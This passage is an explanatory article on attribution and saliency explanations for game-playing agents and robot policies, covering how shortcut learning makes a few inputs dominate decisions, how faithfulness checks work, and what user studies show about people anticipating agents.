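# Why a few observations dominate AI agents' decisions, and whether showing them helps people anticipate the agents

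## What attribution explanations show, and how understanding is measured

An attribution explanation scores each part of an AI system's input by how much it influenced one decision. The scores usually appear as highlighting over an image, called a saliency map, but they can also appear as shading on individual words in a sentence. Researchers developed the basic methods for image classifiers around 2013 and have since applied them to programs that play video games, decision aids and language models.

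An engineer wants to know how a system will behave on inputs nobody has tried yet, and an operator wants to know when to step in. Showing them what mattered in one decision seems like it should help both anticipate the system, but most of the research doesn't test this with people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed 238 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, and only 55 of them included a user study.

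### One screen of a game

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the surroundings are a maze with pellets to eat, ghosts to avoid and an occasional cherry for extra points. The agent's observation, its input at one step, is the screen image. In practice it is often the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ghost is moving. The agent then makes a joystick move, the score may change, and the next screen appears.

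An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into moves. In many game-playing agents, the policy uses a neural network to compute a Q-value for every available move, and the agent makes the move with the highest Q-value. A Q-value, usually written Q(s, a) for screen s and action a, estimates the total future reward if the agent makes that move now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Distant rewards normally count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a pellet worth 10 points that the agent will reach three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, to the total.

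A Q-value therefore summarizes a whole forecast in one number. If "left" has a Q-value of 5.0, you can't tell from that number whether it comes from nearby pellets, the absence of ghosts or some detail in the corner that a human player would ignore. Attribution methods try to show which of these the value depends on.

### Gradients and occlusion

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measures how important each pixel is to an image classifier's score. If a classifier computed its score for "dog" by multiplying each pixel by a fixed weight and adding up the results, the size of a pixel's weight would be its importance. Deep networks are much more complicated, but close to any one image the score behaves approximately as if it were computed this way, and the weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A large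 derivative marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. The paper maps importance by taking the absolute value of each derivative and keeping the largest across the colour channels. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, produces the whole map.

Gradient-based attribution extends from classifiers to agents with little change. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) replaces the class score with the Q-value, so the pixel scores are w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at the current screen.

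The approximation holds only for screens very similar to the one being explained. A gradient gives the effect of making a pixel slightly brighter or darker, but viewers generally want to know what the agent would do if the ghost were not there. The two can be very different. Once a network's response to a ghost has levelled off, dimming the ghost by one per cent may change nothing, and the gradient over it will be close to zero even if the ghost is the whole reason for the move.

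Occlusion deals with removal directly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the top label became "tennis ball". Iyer's group adapted the idea to game objects, because they found that pixel maps of Ms. Pac-Man showed only a vague region of influence. Their program finds each object on the screen, paints over it with the background colour and computes the Q-value again:

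w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive score means the object raises the value of the move, and a negative score means the object lowers it. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects, which is small in an Atari game.

Removing an object from an image means putting something else in its place. A photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything the network was trained on, so part of the change in output may be caused by the square. Some researchers blur the region instead. Scores are faithful if they match what actually drives the output, and this has to be tested separately.

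### The pellet, the ghost and the cherry

Take an invented screen with one pellet, one ghost and one cherry. The agent goes left, and its Q-value for "left" is 5.0.

| Screen | Q-value for "left" | Score of the missing object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything present | 5.0 | |
| Without the pellet | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| Without the ghost | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Without the cherry | 4.9 | +0.1 |

A viewer learns from this that the pellet contributes most to the value of going left, the ghost lowers that value, and the cherry barely matters. Anyone who assumed the agent was after the cherry now has reason to drop that idea.

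But the scores concern the value of "left", and the agent's choice depends on how "left" compares with the other moves. Suppose "right" has a Q-value of 4.5, which falls to 1.5 without the pellet. Then the agent goes left both with the pellet (5.0 against 4.5) and without it (2.0 against 1.5), so the object with the biggest score made no difference to the move. Suppose also that "right" rises to 7.0 without the ghost. Then removing the ghost changes the move, because 7.0 is higher than the 6.5 for "left". The agent went left because of the ghost, even though the ghost's score for "left" is negative. A viewer who sees only the scores for "left" would wrongly conclude that the agent chose it because of the pellet and despite the ghost.

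The scores also come from removing one object at a time, so they need not add up to the total. Here they sum to 1.6, not 5.0. If two pellets lay side by side and either alone would make the corridor worth entering, removing just one would change little, and both would look unimportant.

For predicting the agent, the largest omission is what it would do if the pellet were somewhere else. Two different agents could produce exactly the table above. One heads for the nearest pellet. The other has a network that raises the value of "left" whenever a pellet is anywhere on the screen, perhaps because most of the pellets in its training mazes were on that side. An input like this, which predicts success in training but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut. If the pellet is moved to the right-hand side, the first agent turns right while the second still goes left. Their saliency maps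 for the original screen are identical, even to a careful reader, because the method only tested deleting the pellet, not moving it.

All of this applies to local explanations, each of which accounts for one decision. A global explanation describes behaviour across many situations, for example through a set of if-then rules that imitates the policy or a selection of clips from the agent's play. People who see local explanations have to work out the agent's general behaviour themselves and form a mental model, a working idea of how the agent decides. Fifty saliency maps, each with the pellet in a different place, would let a patient viewer tell the two agents apart, but so would fifty clips of ordinary play without highlighting.

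### What counts as understanding

Experimenters cannot observe a mental model, so they measure what a good one should enable people to do. The outcomes they commonly measure differ more than the word "understanding" suggests.

| Outcome | What the participant does | In the pellet game |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the system's output for a given input | Predicts the agent's turn on a new screen |
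| Counterfactual simulation | Sees one decision, then predicts the output after a change to the input | Predicts the turn once the pellet is on the right |
| Describing the strategy | States the agent's aim, or picks it from a list | Answers that it eats pellets and ignores cherries |
| Choosing the better agent | Compares two agents and picks one | Picks the agent to send into a new maze |
| Appropriate reliance | Follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong | Takes the good move suggestions and refuses the bad ones |
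| Detecting failures | Spots an error, or the conditions that lead to one | Notices that the agent runs into ghosts near the cherry |
| Self-rated understanding or trust | Fills in a questionnaire | Agrees that the agent is easy to understand |

Studies of people working alongside an agent in real time also measure situation awareness, which is roughly how well a person keeps track of what is going on.

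The simulation tests go back to a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In the original version of forward simulation, people saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanations reveal the output, so they had people study explained examples and then predict the system's output on new inputs without explanations. Forward and counterfactual simulation are both still used for language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses forward simulation in two phases, first without explanations and then with them.

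For agents, forward simulation usually means predicting the next move. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that these predictions are easy to score but can also be easy to guess, and that one move reveals little about a game of several hundred. They propose training several agents in the same game on different rewards, then asking people which goal a given agent is pursuing. The experimenter knows the right answer but has to train all of those agents.

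*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Appropriate reliance avoids both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Someone who accepts every suggestion from a system that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad. To measure that ability, an experiment has to analyse separately the cases where the advice was right and the cases where it was wrong.

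### Why the measures come apart

People can do well on one measure of understanding and poorly on another, partly because the measures require different knowledge. Knowing that the pellet dominates this decision may be enough to predict the agent's next move but not help at all in naming its goal. Someone who plays the game regularly can often predict the next move without knowing how the agent works, because a competent agent mostly does what a sensible player would.

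How closely people attend to an explanation matters as well. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content passed some threshold. In one experiment participants predicted the AI's answer, and in another they made the judgement themselves with the AI's recommendation. The AI's answers were explained either by similar meals or by a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People predicting the AI trusted and preferred the similar meals. People making their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's mistakes better with the similar meals. A designer who relied on the decision-makers' ratings would therefore have chosen the version with which people missed more mistakes. The paper's account, which seems right, is that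 predicting the AI forces people to study it, while people making a decision can skim the explanation or skip it.

People's sense that they understand a program can change separately from their ability to predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) tested 200 people on a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Heat maps over the words made the program feel more predictable than bar charts of the same numbers did, but the format had no detectable effect on how many outputs people predicted correctly. Random noise in the program reduced correct predictions but did not change how predictable the program felt. Participants who trusted the program more also predicted it less well, presumably because they expected it to be right, and it mislabeled half of its twenty sample reviews.

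Questionnaires are poor evidence that an explanation works, but they can reveal who is confidently mistaken, and they are relevant to whether people will adopt a tool.

### Chance levels and comparison groups

An accuracy figure means little without knowing how often guessing would be right. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to pick a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal from four options. With a saliency map, participants were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The chance level also depends on the situation. When people predict the agent's next move at a junction with two open exits, guessing is right 50% of the time, so an experimenter who assumed four directions throughout would mistake guessing for skill.

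Predicting an agent's actions better than chance doesn't show that an explanation helped, because people also use what they already know. When Iyer's participants predicted Ms. Pac-Man's next move, those who saw object saliency maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots were right 56.5% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

The same problem turned up outside games. In Hase and Bansal's tests, people correctly predicted a classifier's two-way choice about 63% of the time for film reviews and 71% for income records before they saw any explanations. Without that baseline, researchers would have credited the explanations with all accuracy above 50%. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test items between cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong, so that nobody could do well just by knowing the true answer. However, in their before-and-after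 design, participants saw the same examples again with explanations, and they may have learned something from the second look alone. A separate group that saw the examples twice without explanations would control for this.

Testing whether explanations help people make decisions with an AI's advice takes more than one comparison group. Buçinca's decision experiment had one group with no AI and another that saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation. If people with explained advice do better than people working alone, the recommendation may account for the whole improvement. Only a comparison with the group that saw the recommendation alone can show whether the explanation helped.

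## Why a few observations dominate an agent's decisions

Saliency maps of game-playing agents often show one or two bright patches on an otherwise dark screen. The simplest explanation is that the decision depends on only a small part of the screen. Training may also have led the policy to rely on a shortcut. A map can also look concentrated because of how the attribution method computes and displays its scores, and the same method can hide an important input. Several of these explanations can apply to the same map. A viewer who wants to anticipate the agent needs to tell them apart, because a policy that depends on an accidental cue will fail once the cue is gone, while a flaw in the attribution method does not affect the agent.

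### Decisions that need few variables

Atari agents commonly receive each frame as a grid of 84 by 84 pixels, so an observation of four frames contains 28,224 numbers. The game program needs far fewer numbers to describe the same moment: where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which way they are heading and which pellets remain. Even then, a ghost two squares away may determine the next move regardless of the rest of the maze. Similarly, one item in a language-model agent's long history can determine its next step.

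A policy that ignores most of its input may be a good policy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about object recognition, where a classifier should give the same answer when the object moves to another part of the picture. So a map concentrated on a few observations doesn't by itself show that the policy is flawed.

### Why training finds shortcuts

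In a toy example of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use location. Shape or the number of white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the other two.

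Which rule a network learns depends on what is easiest for that network to learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, would not have learned the location shortcut. But the usual training methods generally favour simple rules. The standard loss for classifiers produces little further learning once one simple predictor gets the answers right, and gradient descent tends towards simple functions. In extreme cases the rule depends on a single pixel. Similarly, an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal does too.

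Even a tiny cue can support a high score. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and based its predictions largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

Agents have even more opportunities for this than classifiers do, because many things on a screen change in step with the agent's own progress.

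### The Sonic scoreboard

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a clear case in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, until the reward reached 5,000, and then tested the agents on 11 new levels. They made a saliency map with a form of occlusion that blurs small regions of the screen. The map highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top-left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

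The timer doesn't affect whether Sonic clears a gap, but it predicts where he is. An agent that plays the same level in the same way reaches the same obstacle at about the same time, so "jump at 14 seconds" can work as well as "jump when there is a gap ahead". The background carries similar information, because it scrolls backwards as Sonic moves forwards. In a new level, the gap comes at a different time, so the timer rule is useless.

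The map only suggested this explanation, but two further experiments supported it. In one, Song and colleagues trained an agent that could observe only the scoreboard, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000. In the other, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network architecture and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains of 8% and 11%, which the paper reports as 10%, are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs.

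The test rewards were still far below 5,000, though the two figures are hard to compare because the test episodes began from various points within the levels. The scoreboard was probably only part of the problem, since the clouds and textures were still visible.

Observational overfitting is the paper's term for a policy's dependence on features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works. Suppose the observation has two parts. One part, f, has the same meaning in every level (Sonic, the enemies, the items), and the other, g, changes from level to level (the background). Suppose also that either part alone reveals the full state of the game. In a single training level, the policy can then take a share α of its information from f and 1 − α from g. Every value of α earns the same reward in that level, so the effect of depending on g appears only when the policy plays a new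 one.

Song and colleagues worked this out for a simple control problem with linear dynamics. In a one-step version they proved that gradient descent cannot remove the dependence on g, so some loss of performance on new levels is unavoidable. In experiments on the longer version, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, and adding layers to the policy network narrowed it. The default set-up had 1,000 irrelevant inputs. A shortcut can therefore be spread thinly over a large part of the observation, although the examples people remember tend to be small bright patches. (Small patches are also easier to build on purpose, as researchers did when they added hint pixels to Atari screens to see whether viewers would notice.)

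### Shortcuts in robot policies

Recent robots often use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded robot episodes. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of coke. The two tasks came from different collections within the pool, so the policies had apparently learned to infer the task from how the scene looked and ignore the instruction.

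A million episodes did not prevent this because of how the pool came together. Different groups recorded its parts separately, each with a narrow range of camera positions, backgrounds and tasks, and the parts barely overlap. Xing and colleagues model the effect with two collections that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common. Let u be the task, which should determine the action, and v the camera viewpoint, which should not. Within each collection the two are independent. Across the whole dataset, their association is

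Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here I is the mutual information between task and viewpoint, H is entropy in bits, and C is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within the two collections. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the association is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the association falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which collection an episode resembles, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among the four possible tasks. Overlap between the collections also weakens the association.

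The researchers checked this on a real robot arm with π0, a widely used robot policy. They trained it further on two objects, each with its own instruction and its own camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, so the two sets of demonstrations had something in common. The success rate rose to 75% and the shortcut behaviour disappeared.

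More variety doesn't always help, though. In a simulated experiment, the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success in unfamiliar combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

Data, too, is only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of the swapped trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although it completed the right task only 10% of the time. The researchers blocked particular inputs at one layer after another and found that visual information pushed the models towards the wrong task in the early layers. The instruction corrected this in SmolVLA's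 later layers, but only weakly in π0's.

During training, the proposed remedy, task scrubbing, keeps disrupting the visual features that identify the task, so that the instruction becomes the more dependable signal. With it, π0's success in swapped trials rose from 0% to 48%, and its wrong-task attempts fell to zero. It was less reliable for a newer version, π0.5, where one training run in three produced a model that still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

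Gerigk and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, penalising attention to the images. Attention is the weight a network gives to each part of its input, and some explanation methods display it as a measure of importance. The penalty made the models' internal representations respond mostly to language, yet π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of swapped trials. An attention map of that policy would have misrepresented what controlled the arm.

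Saliency maps in general have trouble showing viewpoint shortcuts, because a camera angle affects every pixel and has no location in the picture. A map could highlight the gripper and the bowl, which looks sensible, even though the agent's choice of task depended on the camera angle.

### How the method changes the picture

Programs that draw saliency maps commonly divide all the scores by the largest one before choosing colours. In the earlier invented screen, the pellet, ghost and cherry scored 3.0, −1.5 and 0.1, which become 1, −0.5 and about 0.03. Scores of 0.030, −0.015 and 0.001 would produce the same map, although removing any of those objects would hardly change the Q-value. Almost every rescaled map therefore has a bright spot, even when nothing on the screen matters much. One extreme score also darkens everything else. Next to an object that scored 30, the pellet would appear at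 a tenth of full brightness.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, rescale their maps to run from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this can hide properties of a method but argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. That may be fair for a single photograph, but someone watching an agent sees hundreds of maps in a row, and if each is rescaled this way, they can't tell the decisive moments from the trivial ones.

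A different problem, specific to agents, is that an object can have the biggest score without affecting the move, like the pellet in the invented screen. This can happen because a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the move is. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, therefore evaluated maps separately against the Q-value and against the advantage, which measures how much better a move is than the situation's overall value. The map-making methods' performance differed considerably between the two.

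With gradients, the brightest spot may be something minor, simply because the network's response to the decisive object has levelled off. Integrated gradients, a method designed partly for this problem, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input x̄, often a black image, to the actual input x:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Suppose that a ghost's contribution to the output S equals its brightness up to a brightness of 1 and stays at 1 above that, and that the ghost on the screen has a brightness of 2. The gradient at 2 is zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in brightness, 2, gives 1, the ghost's full contribution. This score depends on the baseline, and would be zero if the path started at a brightness of 1.

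### Two reasons to brake

Redundant inputs, like the two pellets side by side, cause problems even for methods that remove inputs entirely. For example, a car might brake with strength 1.00 if it sees a brake light ahead, if the gap to the next car is shrinking, or both. It adds 0.05 if there is a puddle on the road. When all three are present, it brakes with strength 1.05.

| Cue | Braking without this cue | Occlusion score | Braking with only this cue |
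|---|---|---|---|
| Brake light | 1.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shrinking gap | 1.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Puddle | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing either the brake light or the shrinking gap doesn't change the car's decision, because the other is still there, so occlusion scores both at zero. The program then divides every score by the largest one, which leaves the puddle highlighted at full brightness and nothing else highlighted at all. A viewer would conclude that the car is braking for the puddle and would expect it to drive on if the road were dry.

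The last column gives a much better idea of why the car brakes, but it comes from a different test, which removes everything except one cue. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as happens here. An explanation consisting of the brake light alone scores well on the "keep only it" test and zero on the "delete it" test. One consisting of the puddle alone scores higher than the brake light on deletion but much lower on keeping. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is the correct definition of faithfulness, and that the choice must depend on what the explanation is for. For anticipating an agent, the useful test is the one that resembles the change the viewer expects to encounter.

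Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a compromise. To compute them, we add the inputs in every possible order and average the difference each one makes. The brake light makes a difference of 1 when it is added before the gap and 0 when it is added after, so it gets 0.5, and so does the gap. But each cue would also get 0.5 in a car that brakes only when it sees both, even though the two cars behave differently when only one cue is present.

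Removing cues in pairs would expose the redundancy, but it would take many more tests. With 20 objects on the screen, there are 190 pairs and about a million possible combinations. Real observations are often redundant. Brake lights and shrinking gaps, for example, usually occur together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting attribution results, lists correlated inputs among the failure modes that researchers should declare.

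### Testing claims read off a map

People tend to conclude more from a saliency score than it establishes, even when it correctly measures the effect of hiding some pixels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran further experiments for only 3 of the claims. Some claims were hard to test even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

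The researchers tested claims of this kind with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter change the state of the game itself. If the experimenter moves a wall of bricks, Toybox draws a normal screen with the wall in its new place. Adding a grey square or a blur to the image instead produces a screen that the game could never show.

They began with Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents are known for opening a tunnel at one side of the wall and sending the ball through it to the top. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. It became weaker when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well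 did not restore the pattern. The highlighting evidently depended on position as well as on the tunnel. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel. It doesn't rule out aiming, because the experiment measured only the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early. So the agent depended on the score display, much as the Sonic agents depended on theirs. But under each change, the score's brightness varied over time almost as it did in normal play. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness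 ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. A viewer could have learned from the map that the score display mattered, but not which changes to it would lead to the agent's death.

The last claim, which the researchers had formed themselves from watching the maps, was that enemies are more salient when they are close to the player. This would suggest that the agent has learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

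Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but shouldn't count as explanations until someone has tested them. In the Sonic study, for example, a saliency map led the researchers to suspect the scoreboard, and they got evidence by retraining the agent without it.

### Randomising the network

A more basic worry is that a map might not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputing the map after each step. A fully random network has learned nothing, so any resemblance between its map and the original cannot come from learning. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared the maps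 with those of normally trained networks.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces crisp pictures. Its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. For one X-ray from a dataset on children's bone age, the maps for a trained network and a random one were virtually indistinguishable. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

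With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all relation to the original almost immediately. Anyone judging by brightness alone would have noticed little wrong, because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, which keeps the picture visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

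Two replies argued that a method can fail these checks for other reasons. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the test images, most of which contain a single centred object. If a picture shows only a handwritten digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the digit, so the similarity can't be used to judge the method. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the item from one group of categories and ignore the other. The maps highlighted both photographs for untrained networks but only the espresso for the trained one, with Guided Backpropagation as well as plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they think the test,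 done carefully, is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how the checks score maps. A map scores well if it changes when layers are randomised, so pure noise, which is different every time, gets an excellent score. This favours plain gradients, which are noisy. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should stay dark there before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely affect the output, and then the map shouldn't change much either. When they tested maps against the effect of blurring parts of the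 image, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the sanity checks.

The replies are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defense of a map that stays the same when every layer is random, as in the bone-age example. The point about intact lower layers doesn't apply there, but the objection about test images might, because this kind of X-ray has a single main object.

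Huber and colleagues ran the weight-randomising check on five methods that explain Atari agents by altering the screen, using 1,000 screens from each of four games. The blurring method, which also produced the Sonic map, depended only weakly on the weights of the output layer, where the network computes a value for each possible move. Changing the calculation to consider only the chosen move fixed this. The original version may therefore be better at showing what affects the network in general than what decides the move. The conclusion about Sonic still holds because it rests on the retraining experiments.

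Researchers still use the checks as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting at least one of them, together with separate measures of faithfulness and stability. Comparing the scores with direct interventions is a more demanding test, and recent results are modest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) made this comparison for 116 features inside a network, using SHAP, a common way to approximate Shapley values. The scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with how much altering each feature changed the output, and they did not significantly predict whether the output would rise or fall.

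## Spotting an agent that plays well for the wrong reason

The researchers who suspected the Sonic scoreboard were experts who could retrain the agent to check. Someone deciding whether to use an agent may have only recordings of its play and some saliency maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) tested whether non-experts could notice a shortcut under those conditions, using an agent deliberately trained to take one.

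### Hint pixels

In each of three Atari games, the researchers trained new agents to copy a strong expert agent. For some of them, a few hint pixels at the top of every frame encoded the expert's most probable move, so these agents had no need to look at the rest of the game. Control agents had random values in those pixels, so they had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the bricks.

Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues watched the agents play but could not tell the overfit agents, which had the real hints, from the control agents.

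Scores don't reveal this kind of flaw because the hints are still present during testing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers. Test images often contain the same accidental cues as the training images, so a classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag in the corner keeps its high accuracy.

### Blurring one patch at a time

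The researchers made their saliency maps with the blurring method that also produced the Sonic map. For a frame I and a point (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is highest at (i, j) and fades to zero a few pixels away. The altered frame is blurred around (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. If the ball is there, the blur gives the agent less precise information about its position.

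The saliency score of that point is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where π stands for the raw scores that the network gives to the possible moves before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for left, right and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. Blurring the hint pixels changes them to 0.5, 1.5 and 0.0, so S = ½(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.25. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.8, 1.1 and 0.0, so S = ½(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.025. The hint pixels score 50 times as high as the ball, although they shifted the raw scores only about seven times as far. Squaring makes the leading patch look even more dominant than it is.

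These agents also had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. An object can therefore look unimportant because the agent already has the information it needs from earlier frames. In Pong, when a strong agent was lining up a winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent. That is plausible, but the map could look the same if the agent had worked out the ball's path a few frames earlier.

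The overfit agents' maps differed clearly from the control agents' maps in all three games. Both kinds of agent had pixels at the top of the screen, so the difference is good evidence that the highlighting reflected what the agents had learned.

### The student survey

The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout and answered multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

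| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 16.1% (5) | 48.4% (15) | 35.5% (11) |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% (5) | 25.8% (8) | 58.1% (18) |

Students also said what visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball after the plain video, and the same share named the hint pixels after the saliency video. Some still named the ball after the saliency video, which also highlighted it in some frames. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% after the plain video to 32.3% after the saliency video, probably because the saliency map also highlighted the paddle and bricks.

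The result is encouraging, but 31 people is a small sample. Of the 26 who chose an agent after seeing the maps, 18 were right. If all 26 had been guessing, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

The order of the videos is a bigger problem. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the version with explanations always came second, and no group saw the plain version twice for comparison. Asking people the same question again after showing them something new also suggests to them that their answer should change.

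The shortcut was also about as easy to spot as a shortcut can be. The hint pixels appeared in every frame, in a separate patch of the screen away from everything a player would look at, and the students had a sound agent for comparison. Even so, at least 3 of the 21 students who named the hint pixels did not choose the control agent as more robust. No student had to predict what the overfit agent would do without its hints, which an operator would need to know.

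### Dogs on the wrong background

In a harder test, described in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling an image classifier that identifies dog breeds. The participants saw photographs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

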